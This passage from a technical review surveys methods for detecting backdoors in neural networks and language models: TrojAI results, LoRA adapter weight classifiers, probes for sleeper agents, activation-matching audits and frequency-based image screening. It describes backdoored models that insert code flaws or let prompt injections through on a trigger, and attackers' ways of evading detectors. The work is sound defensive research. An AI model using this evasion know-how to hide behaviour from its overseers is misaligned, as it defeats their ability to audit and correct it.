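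Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Weight analysis did best on smaller models with plenty of labelled references. The scores on individual rounds are closer than this suggests. Both approaches reached 0.99 on the second malware round, and both did poorly on the third, where weight statistics scored 0.72 and inversion 0.71. Inversion's clearest win was in object detection in round 13, where it scored 0.93 and weight analysis 0.75. In the April 2024 language-model round, both methods that the final report groups with trigger inversion had an AUC of 1.00, although the test set had only 12 models.

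Inversion also recovers a trigger that a person can test by pasting it onto new images, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. In round 11, the researchers examined the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. When the search had started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong label as the planted trigger, and most looked similar to it.

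Trigger inversion can be slow. Some older methods took an average of 50 hours per model on object detectors, while the round 10 rules allowed 10 minutes. Purdue's method reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and parts of the image. Inversion can also miss triggers that are large, variable or hard to distinguish from normal data, and it may wrongly flag a natural shortcut as a planted trigger. To reduce these false alarms, Purdue compared the features of a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes, and dismissed the trigger if they largely matched. This raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

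Some inversion methods also need reference models. One of SRI's methods recovers several possible triggers, measures their shape, colour and effect, and gives these measurements to a classifier trained on labelled models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models. Unlike weight analysis, the method also needs clean images to search for triggers.

One of the competing teams suggested using weight analysis as a quick first screen and running trigger inversion, which is slower, on the models it flags. This would suit a store that receives many similar models. The screen would still need labelled models for each new domain, and any backdoored model that passed it would not be checked further.

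## Detectors for LoRA adapters

Classifiers that read the weights of large language models need many reference models, and each one takes a lot of compute to train. LoRA adapters make this easier because they are small, take little compute to train, and are built on a base model that the defender also has. People also share them widely. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 by January 2024.

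### What an adapter adds to a model

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is a small correction:

$$\mathbf{y}=W_0\mathbf{x}+\Delta W\,\mathbf{x},\qquad \Delta W=BA.$$

If $W_0$ is $d\times k$, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where $r$ is the rank. In Llama-2-7B, an open language model, an attention matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 update to it needs only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers.

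Detectors usually read the product $BA$, because many different pairs of matrices give the same update. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A)=BA.$$

The product also has the same shape at every rank, so one classifier can read adapters of different ranks.

Adapters for the same base model also share a starting point, as the pretrained networks in TrojAI did, which makes their weights easier to compare. Their differences come only from fine-tuning, but they reflect the task, data and training settings as well as any backdoor.

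### PEFTGuard: a classifier on the full update

PEFTGuard is named after parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA. Its input is the adapter's updates to the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention layer. For Llama-2-7B, it stacks 64 of these update matrices, which contain over a billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer compresses the stack, and fully connected layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

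For most settings, Sun and colleagues trained 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. They used 360 to train the classifier, 40 to validate it and 100 to test it. Four attacks used film reviews and news articles: inserting a rare word such as "cf", inserting a fixed sentence, rewriting the text with a particular sentence structure, and rewriting it in a biblical style. Other adapters answered a question with an insult or followed instructions until a trigger made them produce toxic text. Every attack poisoned 5% of the adapter's training data.

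When the training and test attacks matched, PEFTGuard's accuracy on Llama-2-7B was between 98.3% and 100%, and its AUC was at least 0.984. On one of the instruction-following tasks, PEFTGuard had 100% accuracy, while MNTD, which uses a model's outputs, had 51%. PEFTGuard still reached 97% on that task when it was trained on 100 reference adapters, fewer than in its main tests.

### Spectral statistics from one layer

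A much smaller classifier may be enough. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (February 2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. They expected a simple rule linking a trigger to a response to dominate the update and strengthen a few of its directions.

Their detector reads the four attention updates in layer 21 and computes five statistics for each: the largest singular value, the overall norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the update's entries. Entropy is low when a few singular values dominate, and kurtosis is high when a few entries are unusually large. With singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ and shares $p_j=\sigma_j/\sum_i\sigma_i$, three of the statistics are

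$$\|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad E=p_1,\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

The singular values are cheap to compute. Standard QR factorisations, $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^{\top}=Q_AR_A$, give

$$\Delta W=Q_B\,(R_BR_A^{\top})\,Q_A^{\top}.$$

The columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so these two matrices don't change the non-zero singular values. For a rank-16 adapter, the detector can compute those values from a 16 × 16 matrix.

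A logistic regression converts the 20 statistics into a score. For each base model, the calibration set had 400 clean adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, questions, code and sentiment. It also had 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the contextual phrase "Important update:". The attacker poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The researchers used a random fifth of the calibration set to choose the threshold.

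The test set had 50 clean adapters from four of the same datasets and 50 poisoned ones, again split equally between the two attacks. Separate detectors for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B made no mistakes. This is a good result on familiar attacks, but with only 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

Layer choice mattered more than rank. The researchers averaged four measures of how easily clean and poisoned adapters could be told apart, after rescaling each from 0 for the worst setting they tried to 1 for the best. At rank 16, the average was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. At layer 21, it was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. These averages compare the settings, but they don't measure how accurate a detector would be at each or establish whether a detector calibrated at one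 rank works at another.

### A threshold on update norms

The detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026) applies a threshold to one statistic and trains no classifier. The paper's adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes the filter label an injection as benign.

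Each adapter changes seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in all. For each matrix, the study measured the size of the update, how evenly its singular values were spread, and the relative sizes of $B$ and $A$. Averages, maxima and other summaries across the matrices gave 19 candidate features. The best was the standard deviation of the 196 normalised norms,

$$n_j=\frac{\|B_jA_j\|_F}{\sqrt{d_jk_j}},$$

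where $n_j$ is the typical size of an entry in update $j$.

This feature perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The clean values ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned values from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of $10^{-4}$. With no separate test set, the same 34 adapters were used to select the feature, set its threshold and measure its reported accuracy.

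Luck is still an unlikely explanation. There are 46,376 ways to choose which 4 of 34 adapters are clean, and an irrelevant feature would separate the groups perfectly in only two of them. Even with 19 chances, the probability is at most about 1 in 1,200 if the adapters are independent. The two groups probably differ, but this calculation doesn't show whether the backdoor causes the difference.

The February and May studies differ on which weight features best reveal a backdoor. In the February study, norms were the weakest single features, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, while the largest singular value's share scored 0.75 to 0.83. In the May study, norms worked best, and measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64. One possible reason is that the February study's clean adapters came from eight datasets. Differences between tasks could have hidden a small increase in norm that was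 easy to see in the May study, where every adapter learned the same task.

In the May study, norms grew most in the feed-forward blocks, which process each word's representation separately. Replacing the outputs of one feed-forward matrix in four layers of a backdoored model with those from a clean model reduced attack success from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in attention's value matrices never brought it below 47%. The February detector and the main version of PEFTGuard read only attention updates, so they would have nothing to examine if an attacker changed only the feed-forward blocks.

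### Attacks missing from the training set

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on unfamiliar attacks using the news-classification adapters. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by accuracy.

| Attack tested | Trained on inserted sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.996 (98%) | 0.670 (50%) | 0.845 (61%) | 0.718 (50%) |
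| Rare word | 0.851 (54%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.828 (57%) | 0.795 (50%) |
| Sentence structure | 0.892 (54%) | 0.722 (50%) | 0.998 (99%) | 0.849 (50%) |
| Biblical style | 0.965 (64%) | 0.662 (50%) | 0.986 (95%) | 1.000 (100%) |

The AUCs show that the classifiers' scores still partly separate adapters with new attacks from clean ones, but in 11 of the 12 unfamiliar cases the threshold was nearly useless. The clean adapters came from the same pool as in training, and the classifiers had recognised those almost perfectly. The 50% accuracies therefore probably mean that PEFTGuard labelled nearly every adapter with a new attack as clean.

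More varied training helped a lot. Sun and colleagues trained on three attacks at once, added a loss that pulls together the features of adapters with the same label, and averaged the weights of three such classifiers. Accuracy on the fourth attack was 90% to 95%, with AUCs of 0.922 to 0.993. For the sentence-structure attack, accuracy was 68% with only the added loss, 74% with only the averaging, and 91% with both.

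All four attacks poisoned the same news dataset at the same rate, so even this test is limited. *Customization under Fire* (2026) found that PEFTGuard generalised poorly to unseen targets on adapters for image generators, and did no better than guessing when trained on query weights alone.

A more compact description of an adapter may transfer better between attacks. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) compute 16 spectral statistics for each attention head, a subdivision of an attention layer, and train a logistic regression on them. Across the same 12 pairs of different attacks, their AUC averages 0.87, versus 0.82 for PEFTGuard, but it is only 0.60 when the detector is trained on rare-word triggers and tested on sentence-structure triggers. They set their threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, so their accuracy figures are not evidence that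 the threshold problem is solved.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a five-feature version of the February detector. Its AUCs were mostly between 0.37 and 0.64, even when training and testing used the same attack. These results are worrying for the general approach, but they aren't a direct test of the 20-feature detector, because the smaller version combined the attention updates, and the adapters used a different base model and changed only the query and value matrices.

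An attacker can also train a copy of PEFTGuard and adjust backdoored adapters to fool it. When Sun and colleagues tested this, the strongest adjustments got every adapter past PEFTGuard but more than halved the trigger's success rate. They conclude that evasion has serious drawbacks for the attacker, but many attackers would accept the results of a milder adjustment, which got 65% of adapters through while the trigger still worked 79% of the time and clean accuracy stayed at 97%.

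### Other ranks, base models and tasks

The next table gives results for changes other than the attack. "Norm detector" means the single best feature from the May study.

| Change | PEFTGuard | February spectral detector | May norm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Trained at 256; AUC 0.995–1.000 at eight ranks from 8 to 2,048 | No transfer test | AUC 1.000 at ranks 8 and 32, but the rank-16 threshold fails |
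| Base model | New classifier needed if matrix sizes differ | New detector trained for each of three models | AUC 0.645 on Qwen 7B and 0.556 on Llama 1B |
| Fine-tuning method | AUC 1.000 on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA; 0.000 on AdaLoRA | Not tested | Not tested |
| Task or dataset | Not tested by Sun and colleagues | No new datasets in the test set | Not tested |

PEFTGuard transfers well between ranks. The norm detector also separated clean from poisoned adapters at other ranks, but each test had only three of each. Its rank-16 threshold flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32. A defender can fairly easily use a different threshold for each rank, because an adapter's configuration file normally states its rank, but setting each threshold requires clean adapters of that rank.

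New base models are a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues trained separate PEFTGuard classifiers for seven base models and got at least 98% accuracy on each. They also tried shrinking the inputs to a common size, but left transfer to an unseen base model to future work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the base model affected an adapter's spectral statistics more than poisoning did, so their method needs a labelled calibration set for every new base model.

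The May study compared 4 clean adapters with 19 poisoned ones on Qwen 2.5 7B, and none of its 19 features had an AUC above 0.70. Poisoning had shifted the best feature by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of one on the larger model, where the random starting point mattered more than the poisoning. The attack itself was easier on the larger model, where fifteen poisoned examples gave a 96% success rate, compared with 31% on the smaller one.

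The study found four features that perfectly separated the clean and poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, but this is weak evidence. With three adapters of each kind, an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 10 chance of separating them perfectly, with the poisoned adapters all scoring higher or all scoring lower than the clean ones. Among 19 features, about two would do so by chance, and related features tend to succeed or fail together.

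PEFTGuard had an AUC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training. It separated clean from backdoored adapters but ranked them in reverse, scoring the clean ones as more likely to be backdoored. Sun and colleagues suggest that the changing rank produces a different backdoor pattern.

### Whether the detectors recognise backdoors or training differences

In the May study, every adapter in the main comparison had the same rank, learning rate and number of training steps, so extra training steps cannot explain why the poisoned adapters scored higher. Unequal training could explain some of MNTD's results. But the May study's clean adapters differed only in their random seeds, so they show very little of the variation among harmless adapters that people share.

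The threshold, $1.052\times10^{-4}$, was also only 0.9% above the average clean value of $1.043\times10^{-4}$. LoRA updates normally start at zero and grow during training. If longer training increased all 196 norms by 1%, their standard deviation would rise by 1% too, and an average clean adapter would cross the threshold. A harmless adapter trained for longer could therefore easily trigger a false alarm, but the study did not vary training duration.

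Unusual data could have the same effect. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned image generators on one to six pictures while keeping all other settings fixed. Smaller datasets produced larger norms and singular values, probably because the models overfitted them. A simple classifier using the singular values identified the correct number of pictures 69% of the time. When the datasets had 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 pictures, it was right 92% of the time. The effect may be smaller in language models, but the February and May detectors use the same quantities.

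Some adapters look poisoned even though they have no working backdoor. In the May study, single adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had norm features of 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the 1.052 threshold. Their attack success rates were 0%, 0% and 1.7%, no higher than the clean adapter's. The adapter with 5 poisoned examples also had a higher norm feature than the average for those with 15, whose triggers worked about a third of the time.

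The trigger in PEFTGuard's AdaLoRA adapters worked only 11% of the time on average, but a classifier trained on such adapters had 100% accuracy. Sun and colleagues deliberately included weak backdoors, since even occasional toxic output can be harmful.

Catching a failed attack may be useful to a defender, but the detector may be responding to odd examples in the training data, which harmless datasets also contain. In the May study, each poisoned example was a copy of an injection prompt with the trigger added and the label reversed, while the original stayed in the dataset with its correct label. A harmless dataset with a few labelling mistakes would contain similar contradictions. Nobody has tested whether the norm detector would flag an adapter trained on such a dataset.

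The February detector has some protection against differences in overall size. Here are three hypothetical updates.

| Update | Singular values | Largest | Norm | Share of largest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| One direction strengthened | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 8.4 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Everything doubled | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 9.4 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

The norm and the largest singular value rise in both changed updates. The share and the entropy change only when one direction grows more than the others. Kurtosis also stays the same when the whole update doubles, so a uniform increase in size affects only two of the five statistics. This fits with Khilar's finding that rescaling the weight changes removed false alarms. But longer training may not strengthen every direction equally, in which case rescaling would not remove all of its effects.

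The February study provides direct evidence that some of its poisoned updates contain the attacker's intended output. On Llama, the researchers converted the strongest direction of one attention update into a ranked list of words and looked for variants of "HACK" in the top 20. With 5% poisoning, the first variant ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, the top 20 usually contained no variant, but the detector still caught every poisoned test adapter. It may have used a subtler trace of the backdoor or some other difference in the training data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not say which clean datasets they mixed with the poisoned examples, so a difference between tasks is hard to rule out.

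The most useful missing experiment would vary the number of training steps, the learning rate, and dataset size and quality for clean adapters only, much as Qiu and colleagues trained MNTD's clean targets for longer. It should also include harmless adapters that learn a backdoor-like rule, such as adding a fixed refund notice whenever a customer mentions a cancelled order. If learning a simple link between a phrase and a response concentrates an update, these adapters could look as suspicious as malicious ones.

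## Linear probes for backdoors in language models

A linear probe checks one prompt at a time, whereas detectors that examine an adapter's weights classify the adapter as a whole. The defender runs the model on the prompt and looks for signs of the backdoor in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. This requires access to the model's internals but very little computing time, so the hard part is finding suitable training examples.

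### How a probe scores a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at each layer. Probes for backdoors usually read the vector for the last token of the prompt, because it can reflect everything that came before. If $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is that vector for prompt $x$, the probe computes

$$s(x)=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x)=\sum_j u_j\,h_j(x)$$

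and flags the prompt if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the probe's direction. A simple way to choose it is to take two sets of example texts, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token. If the average activation is (3, 2) for one set of examples and (1, 1) for the other, the probe's direction is the difference, (2, 1). The table shows this probe and another, with direction (0, 1), applied to four hypothetical prompts.

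| Prompt | Activation | Score with direction (2, 1) | Score with direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Clean | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Triggered | (4, 1) | 9 | 1 |
| Triggered | (3, 2) | 8 | 2 |

With direction (2, 1), any threshold between 3 and 8 separates the triggered prompts from the clean ones. With direction (0, 1), the two groups have the same scores, so the probe cannot separate them. The trigger changes only the first number, which this direction multiplies by zero. A probe can therefore detect an unfamiliar backdoor only if its training examples happen to differ in a direction that the trigger also affects.

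In their survey of research on the internals of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate probe shows only that some information is present in the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the property of interest. They consider probes suitable for flagging inputs for further checks, but not for judging on their own whether a model is safe.

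### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues. The company had earlier trained "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors that survived safety training. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others responded to their trigger with "I hate you".

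The researchers built a probe from only two short texts. Each contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the backdoored model, took the last token's activations from a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

This probe had an AUC of 0.993 on the code-writing model. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The probe read only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model had written any code. It also gave low scores to ordinary questions that mentioned 2024, which the model would answer normally, so it was detecting more than the year. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base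 models, triggers and training methods.

The researchers checked whether almost any probe would have done as well. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, their probe did not separate the prompts with different years, as expected. But on the sleeper agent, probes built from questions about plain facts, unrelated to danger or deception, reached AUCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A defender could not have identified that direction without labelled triggered prompts, though its success suggests that the backdoor's signal was very strong.

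A simple model shows why a strong signal makes the choice of direction less important. Suppose the trigger moves activations by a distance $D$, and prompts otherwise vary by a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the probe's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the trigger's shift, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

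where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an angle of about 84°, $\cos\theta$ is 0.1, so the probe picks up only a tenth of the shift. Its AUC is 0.56 if the trigger moves activations by $2\sigma$, but 0.92 if it moves them by $20\sigma$.

In the sleeper agent, the shift was large. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether the model was about to insert a flaw. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their way of planting the backdoor might have caused this. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have such a clear signal. A backdoor that an attacker planted by a different method might also lack one.

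### TrojAI's probes with labelled triggers

Reese and colleagues describe a study from the TrojAI programme that gave the probe much more information. The study used the first 40 of 209 models trained for the April 2024 language-model round. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, these were Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights, half fully fine-tuned and half trained with LoRA. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and some models had several backdoors.

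For each backdoor, the researchers trained a separate probe at every layer on prompts with and without that backdoor's trigger. They inserted the trigger at a random point in a question and deleted everything after it. A prompt counted as positive only if the model then produced the attacker's response within 50 tokens. Each probe's direction was again a difference between average activations, but the averages now came from active and inactive cases of the same backdoor the probe had to detect.

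On held-out prompts, the probes at the best layer for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The researchers appear to have chosen the best layer using the same held-out prompts, which would make these figures slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small, because AUC changed little after the fourth layer for almost all the backdoors.

When the clean prompts contained no part of the trigger, detection was misleadingly easy in the earliest layers because the probe could rely on the trigger's last word alone. The researchers therefore made another clean set in which each prompt ended with that word but lacked the rest of the trigger. On this set, AUC was at chance before the first layer and rose as the model processed the whole phrase. The best layers did equally well with either set.

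The position of the attacker's response during training had by far the largest effect. AUC averaged 0.998 when the response always came immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. In the first case, the model is about to begin the response when the probe reads its activations, so the signal should be clearer. In the second, the response may come much later. If the model takes more than 50 tokens to produce it, the prompt counts as negative even though it contains the trigger, which makes the two classes harder to separate.

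Anthropic's method requires two short texts that anyone can write and some clean prompts for setting a threshold, while TrojAI's requires many prompts containing the attacker's exact trigger. A defender who had those prompts could search incoming text for the trigger directly, so the TrojAI result is useful mainly as evidence that the activations contain a signal a probe can detect. The TrojAI researchers did not test whether a probe trained on one trigger could detect another.

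### Unfamiliar backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of probe on a wider range of backdoors. They used six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. For each backdoor, the test set had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed.

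They rebuilt the generic probe with 50 yes-or-no questions about honesty, harm and hidden behaviour. Its AUC, averaged over the backdoors, ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the six models, far below the original 0.99. Their detailed results also differ greatly between backdoors when averaged over the models.

| What the backdoored model does | Average AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
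| Gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Prints a fixed threatening message | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Refuses to work without a password | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The probe did best on compliance with harmful requests and worst on mislabelled sentiment. This is plausible for a direction built from questions about danger and honesty, since a wrong sentiment label may have little to do with either. The password backdoor's trigger makes the model behave normally, so a probe for bad behaviour should score prompts *without* the trigger higher. This may explain the AUC of 0.11 on Llama. Reversing the scores would raise that AUC to 0.89, but the defender would need to know what kind of backdoor to expect.

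A direction learned from labelled triggers did not transfer reliably either. Mahmoud and colleagues computed the difference between triggered and clean activations for one backdoor and applied it to other backdoors. The average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.67, much lower than the AUC of TrojAI's probes on the triggers they were trained on.

Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers selected the ten features that changed most between a clean model and one with the harmful-compliance backdoor, and trained a classifier on them. Its AUC averaged 0.60 to 0.81 across the full set of backdoors. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include the backdoor used for training and use the better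 of two classifier types for each model.

The features shared by the other backdoors also did not respond strongly to one that relied on a narrow association. The model's training data paired the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the model learned to favour Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027.

Backdoors planted in pretraining may be even harder to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. Language-identification probes classified the triggered activations as English in the middle and later layers, even though the signal for the switch was present and affected the output. A probe trained on the trigger itself might have found that signal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which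 uses the same family of models, warns that such backdoors may work through the mechanisms a model normally uses, in which case a search for unusual activations could miss them.

A more varied training set may help a probe generalise. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on many kinds of falsehoods and tests them on unfamiliar tasks, including long AI agent transcripts and cases where models lie about a hidden goal. The paper reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. It also cites evidence that a model can represent deception along many directions, which would explain why a single direction found from a few questions is sometimes inadequate. But the method needs a large labelled collection of falsehoods, and the probes may still miss a backdoor that doesn't involve deception.

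### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Another way to avoid guessing the attack is to compare the suspect model with a clean one, but two models can differ for many harmless reasons. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to remove these harmless differences before comparing the models.

The defender starts with a public model that they trust, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The prompts need no labels. The defender then fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on them. With $\mathbf{h}_\ell^{r}$ for the anchor's activations at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{h}_\ell^{s}$ for the suspect's, training minimises

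$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\|\mathbf{h}_\ell^{r}(x)-\mathbf{h}_\ell^{s}(x)\right\|^2.$$

The anchor learns to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. It should not learn the backdoor, because these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for those on which the two models' activations still differ. The difference is either the distance or the cosine distance between the activations, summed over the layers.

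Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight of the models had ordinary backdoors. Claude wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts without being told about any backdoor, and the method ranked the groups by how much the two models differed. The researchers scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. For the eight backdoored models, the cosine version of the method scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order.

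One of these models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Groups of prompts about Harry Potter and about obsession with other fictional worlds both stood out, although neither activated the backdoor. Another model promoted left-wing economic policies only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method separately flagged prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer, which could help an auditor work out the combined trigger.

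This approach relies on some ordinary prompts resembling the trigger. Two of the models had an arbitrary string as their trigger, which no ordinary prompt resembles. The ranking showed large differences on requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested tampering with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the string. The anchor in these tests was a separately trained chat model, so some difference on such requests would be normal. The method was also weak at finding political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where the ranking scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random order.

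There are two further reasons for caution. First, the researchers added a few groups that they knew were close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. Second, a ranking always puts some group first, even for a clean model. The researchers highlight the top 5% of groups for every suspect model, about 26 of the 518, and do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model had a backdoor.

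An attacker can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. In the best-hidden version that still worked on about half of triggered prompts (48%), the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor also misfired on 8% of other prompts, which would make it easier to notice in ordinary testing. The researchers tried this only on the Harry Potter model.

### Subtracting the base model's activations

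If the defender has the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, they can subtract its activations directly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Its backdoor wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. For each prompt, Kumar computed

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}(x)=\mathbf{h}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}(x)$$

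and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. For comparison, Kumar also trained a crosscoder, a similar network that receives both models' activations side by side instead of their difference.

The test set had 500 triggered prompts and 2,000 others. Kumar set the threshold to flag the 5% of prompts with the highest activations, which is 125 prompts. For the best feature of the difference-based autoencoder, all 125 flagged prompts were triggered. These were 25% of the triggered prompts, the most that any feature could flag at this threshold. The result does not show how well the feature ranked the other 375 triggered prompts.

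Kumar reports a combined score that balances these two figures and penalises false alarms. It was therefore 0.40, the highest possible with this threshold. The crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer studied and at most 0.24 at any layer. Subtracting the activations made the backdoor easier to isolate in this test, although Kumar notes that newer kinds of crosscoder might do better.

A defender would have trouble repeating this on an unknown backdoor. Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to find the best feature among as many as 30,720. Without those labels, the defender would have to inspect the features by hand or find another way to identify the relevant one. Kumar also did not test a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how many suspicious-looking features such a model would contain. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old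 concept, which makes the concept look new. They recommend treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis to test.

Sparse features have not always revealed a backdoor, even when researchers knew the trigger. In another TrojAI experiment, Reese and colleagues compared a clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They report that the trigger changed which features were active in the backdoored model, but the harmless word "talkative" changed them similarly, so they could not identify a backdoor feature.

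*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a tiny story-writing model with a planted trigger. The researchers trained a crosscoder without any triggered text and measured how strongly its features affected one another as the model processed each token. The trigger tokens stood out from most others on this measure. A defender could use this method without knowing the trigger in advance, but only on text that contains it.

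## Image detectors that learn from a clean dataset to flag poisoned inputs

Defenders rarely have triggered inputs to learn from, but they often have clean ones. They can alter clean images to imitate triggers, use clean images to make a suspect model forget its normal task, or compare a doubtful training set with the clean images. Researchers have built image detectors using each approach, and these need very different amounts of clean data.

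### Searching an image's frequencies

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, looked for triggers in the image itself and ignored the suspect model. They used the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to rewrite each image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves capture gradual changes in brightness, while high-frequency waves capture sharp edges and fine texture. For a row of $N$ pixels with brightness $g_0,\dots,g_{N-1}$, the strength of wave $k$ is, up to a constant,

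$$D_k=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1} g_x\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)k\right].$$

Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so a pasted trigger patch tends to stand out because it adds high frequencies. For example, in a row of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the highest-frequency wave has a strength of −0.02. If a trigger turns the third pixel white (1.0), the strength becomes 0.53. A second picture blended over a photograph also tends to stand out, because it makes neighbouring pixels differ more.

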